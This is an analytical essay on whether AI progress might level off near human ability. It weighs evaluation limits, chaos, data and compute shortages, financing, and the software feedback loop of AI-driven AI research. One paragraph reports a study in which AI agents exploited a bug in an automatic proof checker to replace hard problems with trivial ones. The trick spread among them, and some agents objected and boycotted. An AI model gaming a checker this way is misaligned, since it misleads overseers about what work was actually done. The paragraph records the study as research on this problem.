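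Talkie's training text runs well past 1915, so general relativity would not be a fair test for it. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The writer Robin Sloan tried a similar test, asking Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic. Claude Shannon made that connection in 1937, and it became the basis of digital circuit design. Talkie replied that logic had nothing to do with electricity. Sloan does not consider this a fair test either, since nobody has yet trained Talkie to reason at length.

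The developer of a smaller model tried to train it to reason about puzzles of this kind. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model first learned from 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of the time, such as the photoelectric effect. Some of its answers pointed towards the later theories, while others explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Even a much better result would be hard to interpret, because whoever picks the observations already knows which ones turned out to matter, whereas Einstein had to work that out for himself.

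Later knowledge can also leak in through the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this by asking historical models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' knowledge generally stops at their cutoff dates. But a correct answer about an event before the cutoff might still come from a modern account that was mistakenly included in the training text.

A clean pass on Hassabis's test would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, but a small model's failure would only weakly support it. Even if the barrier is real, it might only slow progress. Genewein and colleagues suggest AI could get past it by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them against the physical world. Progress would then depend more on the speed of experiments and less on that of computers.

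### Grading work beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues consider the evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to AI improving itself. Put as an argument for a ceiling, it has two premises:

1. An AI system can keep improving only if something can tell its better work from its worse work.
2. Human judges, and tests that rely on their answers, cannot do this for work far beyond the judges' own level.

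The conclusion is that progress stalls a little above the level of the best judges.

But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid. Fields differ in whether checking requires an expert and in how long it takes.

| Kind of work | What provides the check | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal mathematics | A proof-checking program | Hours or less for most proofs |
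| Software with good tests | The tests | Minutes |
| Forecasting | What actually happens | Days to years |
| Drugs and materials | Experiments | Weeks to years |
| Policy, strategy, choice of research topic | Mostly human judgement | Often quick, but only as good as the judges |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that software can check proofs too long for people to check by hand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The Lean proof has 17 million lines, which Williams says is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Mathematicians nevertheless settled within a day that the proof was correct.

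The Lean and Mathlib communities established that the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent programs accept the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). None of this requires anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. The range of mathematics that Lean can check easily is also growing because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains, later proofs can use any result added to Lean's library.

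However, AI systems can learn to exploit the checker, and a system that trains against a faulty one may become very good at finding its faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. When they got stuck, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Because proof checkers can be exploited in this way, it mattered that the Lean and Mathlib communities compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with their own statement of the hypothesis.

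The evaluation problem is worse in fields where only people can judge the result. Competition helps in some of these fields, because a debate or a market can produce a winner without anyone knowing the best strategy. Graders can also use AI to find mistakes they would miss. Neither fully substitutes for knowing the answer when a policy's effects take 20 years to appear. AI's weak results at designing evaluations for METR fit this pattern.

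A lot therefore depends on how well skills transfer. If practice on proofs and programs also makes a model better at strategy, it could pass the best human strategists before anyone could grade its strategy properly. If it doesn't, a ceiling near human ability could persist in strategy long after models had passed human ability in mathematics. The rise in the Remote Labor Index, which covers many kinds of freelance work, suggests some transfer, but it does not show whether the transfer continues above the level of the professionals.

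### Tasks that leave little room

No AI can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, because the child can already play perfectly. Much important work might have a similar ceiling, though a less obvious one. Chaos, slow experiments and hard computations limit what anyone can achieve. If the best people are already close to those limits, greater intelligence will not improve the results much.

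The case for chaos is the easiest to put in numbers. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially. If an error of size e doubles every d days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

t = d × log₂(E / e)

Suppose d, the time a forecast's error takes to double, is two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements might gain very little.

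*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* extends this to human affairs and expresses doubt that an AI a thousand times smarter than people could predict complex systems much better than they do. But people rarely need long-range predictions to succeed. Chess players cannot foresee their opponents' moves, yet the better player usually wins by responding well to them. Chaos limits long-range planning much more than quick adaptation, where a fast machine might have a large advantage.

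Slow experiments are a better argument for a slowdown than for a ceiling. An AI can think of a new drug in seconds, but cells take just as long to grow and patients still take months to respond. Better judgement about which experiments to run would make some of them unnecessary. The rest would take time, but each would add to what the AI knew.

Computational hardness sets exact limits, but these often don't determine whether AI can surpass people. Perfect chess would require searching a game tree too large for any realistic computer, yet chess programs play far better than any person by using good approximations. To predict a ceiling near human ability, one would need to show that a problem is hard both to solve exactly and to approximate better than people already do. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists understand the limits of approximation much less well than the limits of exact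 solution. For many problems, building approximations may be the only way to find out how good they can get.

A limit set by the task applies to individuals, groups and AI alike. If the best expert's weather forecasts are close to the best possible, a large organisation of experts cannot do much better either. Such limits would reduce the number of tasks on which superintelligence is possible. They would not produce the predicted plateau, in which AI beats the best individuals but remains below well-organised groups.

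### Why the human level would be an odd place to stop

One reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* replied that growth would probably follow an S-curve, but with a top far above the human level, because machines don't share the limits that biology and evolution placed on human intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and its brain has to run on the energy the body can spare. An adult brain uses something like 12 watts. Neurons typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of steps per second. Evolution worked slowly, through random mutations, and favoured intelligence only as far as it helped people survive and have children.

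It would then be a coincidence if the ceiling for machines fell just above the ceiling for people. If the machine ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere in the first ten orders of magnitude of effective compute above human level, and the mildly superhuman range covers one of them, the chance that the ceiling lies in that range is 10%. This figure depends entirely on those assumptions, but any wide spread of possibilities gives a fairly low probability.

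Each of the arguments about copying, concepts and grading is an attempt to explain the coincidence by a link between AI and people, which could hold AI near the human level even though its hardware is nothing like a brain. The point about the birth canal rebuts the assumption that human intelligence is close to a natural maximum, but it does not answer these arguments.

Digital minds also have advantages that grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list several:

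- They can read several books in seconds.
- More compute can make them think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
- Their working memory and capacity to memorise can be far larger than a person's.
- They can move to better hardware, whereas people cannot replace their brains.
- Owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share experience directly, even by averaging the changes that learning makes to their networks.

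Human experts take decades to train and eventually die, whereas if one AI system discovers a better method, all its copies can have it the same day. This further weakens the copying argument, because every system can soon copy a rare discovery.

Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know to share it at all. Machines that can exchange huge amounts of raw information might not need such abstractions, and so might never develop them. On the other hand, people learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that better learning algorithms are possible. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* answers that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance.

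There is also a mathematical description of how much room lies above us. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among Genewein's co-authors, define the intelligence of an agent π as its average success across all tasks that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such task μ. V is the agent's expected reward in the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more compute. The simplest approximations need enormous increases in compute for small gains. The theory makes a natural maximum near the human level implausible, but this doesn't mean that going far beyond that level is practical.

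Genewein and colleagues judge a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, but their judgement is about collectives of AI systems. They allow that something like the abstraction barrier might keep each individual system near human level while many copies working together went much further. Their report is therefore better evidence against a plateau in what AI can achieve than against a plateau in how intelligent any one system becomes. They also expect that when a plateau will come, and at what level, will remain hard to predict.

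### The results of 2026

The copying argument does not rule out AI contributing to a major discovery, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. It is less clear how much Claude contributed to the discovery. Torres cites a report in *Quanta* that contrasts months of expert guidance by Alpöge with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

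It is harder to tell whether the proof broke the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity produces a new framework, as quantum theory did. They place AI's achievements, including new theorems, mostly in the first two kinds. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like combination on a huge scale. There may also be a new concept somewhere in the proof's 17 million lines, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. If recombining existing concepts can settle a question that had been open since 1859, AI could go far beyond human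 achievements without breaking the barrier.

The new algorithm for minimum spanning trees involved much less human guidance. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a deterministic algorithm that finds one in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three of them verified, simplified and clarified the result.

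This result is evidence against a ceiling on AI's ability, but the task left little room for improvement. Any algorithm has to look at every link at least once, so nobody can beat linear time by more than a constant factor. Human researchers had already come close, with a linear-time algorithm that used random choices and a deterministic one that was slower only by a factor that hardly grows with the size of the input. AI solved a famous, decades-old problem, but the practical gain in speed may be negligible.

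Medical diagnosis had much more room for improvement. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were not close to the limit of what the evidence allowed, since the system more than doubled their score on the hard cases. But the study does not show that AI has passed the best human diagnosticians, because a hospital would normally refer such cases to specialists or discuss them in a team.

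Forecasting looks most like a case of a ceiling near human ability. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that. The bots caught up quickly and then stayed level for a season. This pattern would appear if both teams were close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but it would also appear briefly if the bots were overtaking the professionals, especially if the results are noisy.

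Two seasons are too few to tell which it is. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would be a useful test. If the average did clearly better than either team, each must have information or insight that the other lacks, and forecasts on these questions could still improve. If the average did no better, that would be weaker evidence for a ceiling, because the teams might share the same blind spots.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that no model answered all the repeats and variants correctly.

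A small error rate can produce a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has about an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Models score worse on this exam than they would on a random set of easy questions, because the exam started from questions that some model had already got wrong. Even so, these failures are below human ability, so it is hard to describe them as a ceiling just above it.

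### What "mildly superhuman" means for an uneven profile

These results show that AI's ability relative to humans varies by task. It has helped to prove a theorem that had defeated the best mathematicians, it is far ahead of generalist physicians on hard simulated cases, and it is about level with professional forecasters. It also makes mistakes about pictures that most people would not make. Averaging these results into one figure would require deciding how much each kind of work matters, and different weights could put the same system above or below the human level.

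An AI's success at a whole job often depends most on its weakest skill. Suppose a job needs ten skills, any of which can ruin the result. If an AI gets nine of them right 99.9% of the time and the tenth 86% of the time, it completes the job correctly about 85% of the time. Making the nine strong skills perfect would add less than one percentage point, while raising the weak one to 99.9% would take the success rate to 99%. Someone who looked only at completed jobs might therefore see a plateau for years and then a sudden jump, although most of the skills had never had a ceiling.

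A forecast of mildly superhuman AI is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the kinds of work it covers. A ceiling near human ability is most plausible for work that depends on human judgement or has little room for improvement, and least plausible for mathematics and programming. AI research is the most important kind of work for predicting a takeoff, and it includes a lot of programming but also slow experiments and decisions about what to try next. A system far better than people at AI research could change the whole forecast even if it still misread simple pictures.

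## Whether shortages of data, money, power or chips could flatten progress

AI progress could also level off without reaching any ceiling if developers run short of text, money, chips or electricity. They have used more of each every year.

### Why slower growth in compute can look like a ceiling

Suppose that each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before. The pace of progress then depends on the logarithm of the growth in effective compute:

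steps per year = log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues (1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) and shows how progress changes as these sources of growth stop.

| What still grows | Growth in effective compute | Steps per year | Years per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25× | 1.05 | 0.95 |
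| Chips and algorithms | 4.5× | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Chips only | 1.5× | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| Nothing | 1× | 0 | – |

If spending alone stops growing, progress slows by a little over a third. If algorithms also stop improving, perhaps because researchers lack the compute for their experiments, a step that used to take about a year takes almost six years. Anyone with two or three years of such data could easily conclude that AI had hit a ceiling.

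Even a moderate slowdown matters a lot for long-range forecasts. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), calculates that AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

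### The data wall

Language models get most of their general knowledge from human-written text, and developers' use of that text has grown much faster than the supply. The "data wall" is the point at which developers run out of suitable new text and further training stops helping much. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that training runs will use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

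Their estimate, updated with figures from 2024, starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. A page has about 7,000 bytes of text and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times, which makes it worth up to five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving about 400 trillion usable tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years.

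Finding more text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines do not index, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens. This is six times as much as the indexed web, but it would add only about two years of supply if demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year.

However, the data shortfall by 2030 might be small. Training efficiently on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, four times as large, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Under the usual scaling laws, the best amount of data grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a run of that size would need about twice as much text as there is.

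Developers can try to fill the gap with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. But if models repeatedly train on the output of earlier models, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear, a problem called model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes to avoid this by training a model to turn human text into new training text that stays faithful to its source. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) objects that synthetic text is less varied than human writing and that nobody can reliably verify its quality on open-ended subjects.

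These objections are much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers. Genewein and colleagues think AI may get past the data wall fairly smoothly by learning from its own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. But generating this data takes compute. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, its developer has to run a hundred attempts to get one useful example. The shortage of text would then become a shortage of compute, at least for work that a computer can check.

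Little evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data is holding back the best models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous leader scored 169. The new score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but it is only one data point.

### Money

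Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle lead the construction of AI data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that their combined capital spending more than quadrupled in five years, from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Its projection for 2026 is above $800 billion. Their spending would then exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

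The companies have also promised to spend much more. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments as of late October (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it covers more than AI chips. The boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations earn in cash.

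Borrowing covers a growing part of the difference. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the market more likely to spread. It also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

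Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly that much: $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, backs $30 billion of the chip loans. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%.

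The same deal illustrates the circularity that worries the Bank. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a large customer and might have to pay lenders up to $29 billion at the same time. Lenders' willingness to fund such deals in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they would do after a large default.

AI spending also cannot keep growing this fast for many years unless the economy grows much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI capital spending could reach about $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of world output. For the leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute every year, total spending would eventually have to more than double annually. Even doubling would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

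Mildly superhuman AI could earn enormous sums, which would give investors a strong reason to pay for the next system. Money is therefore more likely to run short before AI reaches the predicted plateau than afterward. The main exception would be if competition pushed prices so low that AI companies kept little of the value they created.

### Chips and power

New computing capacity is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge came as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

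Training and research depend on the whole stock of working chips, which each year's sales add to. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the past year's sales make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales then stay at that level, the stock grows by 60% in the next year, 38% in the year after and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. The growth rate of compute could therefore fall towards zero while factories ran at full capacity.

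The leading developers could keep growing for a while despite such a slowdown by taking a bigger share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry. A slowdown in chip production might therefore take years to affect the best models.

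Longer training runs are a similar one-off source of growth. They let developers use more compute, but a run that lasts too long misses out on better chips and algorithms that arrive in the meantime. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed how growth in training compute might slow from about fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once runs stopped getting longer.

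The capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power has grown 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so newer chips can raise this capacity by more than they raise arithmetic speed. This makes very large numbers of AI workers more plausible even if training slows down.

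Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, and more efficient models will close part of the gap. If a gap remains, companies will have to choose between serving customers and doing research, and the compute available for improving AI could grow more slowly than total compute.

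Physical bottlenecks limit how quickly more money can fix this. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in AI chip production. Data centres also need large grid connections and suitable sites, and local opposition can delay them. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers in the United States alone to complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Running nonstop, these data centres would use as much electricity as about 155 million average American households, more than the country has.

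### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn these concerns into a forecast. In their model, a system's time horizon Y depends on its training compute C and on a multiplier A for the quality of its algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

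Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Because everything in front of the last term is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which lengthens a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

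A test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose in a roughly straight line with compute but levelled off a little among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. At 50% reliability, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years, or by seven if γ falls as compute grows, as the slight levelling-off might suggest.

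The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, not the number of researchers, limits research. If the model also included human researchers, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers are a larger issue because their numbers and skill could grow much faster than those of a human staff. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, and that it would stop being accurate if one began.

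Events since the forecast also cast doubt on the proportion it assumes between horizon growth and compute growth. In the OpenAI data up to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. By November 2026, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Unless its research compute has grown much faster than that, something else now contributes more than it used to. Training models to reason and AI help with research are two candidates. A compute slowdown would probably still delay progress, but perhaps by less than the model predicts.

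### Why a shortage can end and a ceiling cannot

Imagine two worlds in which AI ability has been flat for five years. In one, each tenfold increase in effective compute still buys a full step in ability, but compute has stopped growing. In the other, ability follows a curve with a ceiling L:

ability = L × C / (C + K)

K is the amount of compute at which ability is half the ceiling, L. In the second world, developers already have 99 times that amount, so ability is at 99% of L. If developers in both worlds get a thousand times as much compute, ability rises by three steps in the first world but only from 99% to 99.999% of L in the second.

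Developers could test whether scarce compute or a ceiling on ability explained a plateau without waiting for more compute. They could train small, medium and large models with the same algorithms, as in the Llama and Qwen comparison. If the large model clearly outperformed the medium one, by about as much as the medium one outperformed the small one, scarce compute would be the likelier explanation. If the differences shrank towards zero, a ceiling would be likelier. The test has limits, since returns might also vanish just beyond the largest model anyone could train, or a new training method might raise the ceiling.

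How long a shortage lasts depends on its cause. Investors can change their minds within months, while power plants and chip factories take years to build. Human text will never again be as plentiful relative to demand as it was in 2020, so a data shortage ends only if developers find a substitute. If investment collapsed, the existing chips would remain, and new owners could keep using them. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" if spending on compute goes flat, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving.

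A plateau caused by scarcity would therefore be temporary unless somebody maintained it. If spending stayed flat and algorithms did not improve, chips that improved 1.5-fold a year would deliver a thousandfold increase in effective compute in about 17 years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the same increase would take less than five years. AI that designed chips and ran the factories could shorten the wait further.

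## Whether AI research done by AI would speed up or fizzle out

Better software can make up for a shortage of chips, and AI systems may soon do most of the work of improving that software. If each improvement helped them find the next one sooner, AI could pass the predicted plateau without any new chips. If improvements became too hard to find, progress would slow, though it would not necessarily level off.

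### The software feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has a system that can do everything its human researchers do, and that its stock of chips stays fixed. The company runs as many copies as the chips allow and has them develop better software. Some discoveries reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make each copy a better researcher. Both increase the effort that goes into the next discovery, in a process called the software feedback loop.

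Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed the loop in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that requires 18, the four researchers now running take four and a half months. This loop fizzles because each doubling takes longer than the last.

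If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but here the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The first AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. However, the first systems that can replace researchers might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

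### The threshold at r = 1

The number r is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If S is the level of software, E is that total effort and both start at 1, then:

S = E^r

On fixed chips, the AI workforce is proportional to S, so with suitable units of time:

dE/dt = S

Differentiating the first equation gives dS/dt = r × E^(r−1) × dE/dt. Replacing dE/dt with S and E with S^(1/r), then dividing by S, gives the proportional growth rate of software:

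growth rate = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

The sign of the exponent determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises.

Ten doublings multiply S by 1,024. At r = 0.7, the exponent is about −0.43, so growth slows to about a twentieth of its initial rate. At r = 1.2, the exponent is about 0.17, so growth speeds up to about three times its initial rate. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of one month.

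| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1/1,024 of the first rate | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 1/20 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 102 times | 2.7 months |

The one-month figure for the first doubling is a guess. Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that the arrival of a huge AI workforce might cut this to a month or two. This initial speedup would not depend on r. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the first five doublings would take about ten months and make software about 32 times as efficient. That is more than the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate,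 and it would require no new chips. AI could therefore get well past the predicted plateau before progress fizzled out.

### Why a fizzle is not an S-curve

Solving the two equations for r below 1 gives:

S = (1 + (1 − r) × t)^(r / (1 − r))

Here one unit of t is the time the first AI workforce would need to repeat all the research done so far. Software improves as a power law with no ceiling. At r = 0.7 the exponent is about 2.3, so software improves by a larger absolute amount each year than the year before, although its proportional growth rate falls.

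Progress could still look like a plateau. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, the first ten doublings of software add about three steps and take four and a half years at r = 0.7. The next ten also add about three steps, but take almost 87 years. Someone watching from year ten might reasonably report that AI had stopped improving, but would be wrong to infer a ceiling, because more chips would still increase its ability.

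The loop levels off only if r itself falls towards zero. This happens in Chalmers's example, in which each improvement is half the size of the last. There must also be some limit to what software can do with a fixed stock of chips, and r has to reach zero there. If r started above 1, progress would first accelerate, then slow once r dropped below 1, and finally flatten. The result would be an S-curve whose height would depend on how far away the limit was.

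Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first systems that can replace researchers, since developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* predicts that returns will drop near the theoretical limit for the available hardware, but says they could stay high for a while if today's systems are far from that limit. So r below 1 would support the forecast that progress slows, but the claim that it stops near human ability would need a separate argument.

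### Estimates of r

We can estimate r from human research before AI takes over that research. If software efficiency grows by 28% a year while cumulative research effort grows by 7%, r is about 4. Eth and Davidson get roughly those figures for algorithms in general, using US programming jobs and computer science degrees as a rough measure of effort. Their other estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
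| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields to leading AI systems, but the estimate for it has a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. The estimate also assumes that the number of researchers is a good measure of effort, although their average quality may have changed. And it measures how cheaply developers could train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run that system.

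Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward. Fine-tuning and tools built around a model add to the gains from better training algorithms, and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. They then halve the range, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while their supply of compute was growing. The upward adjustments are educated guesses, and they affect the result a lot. Without them, halving the estimate for image recognition gives an r of 0.7.

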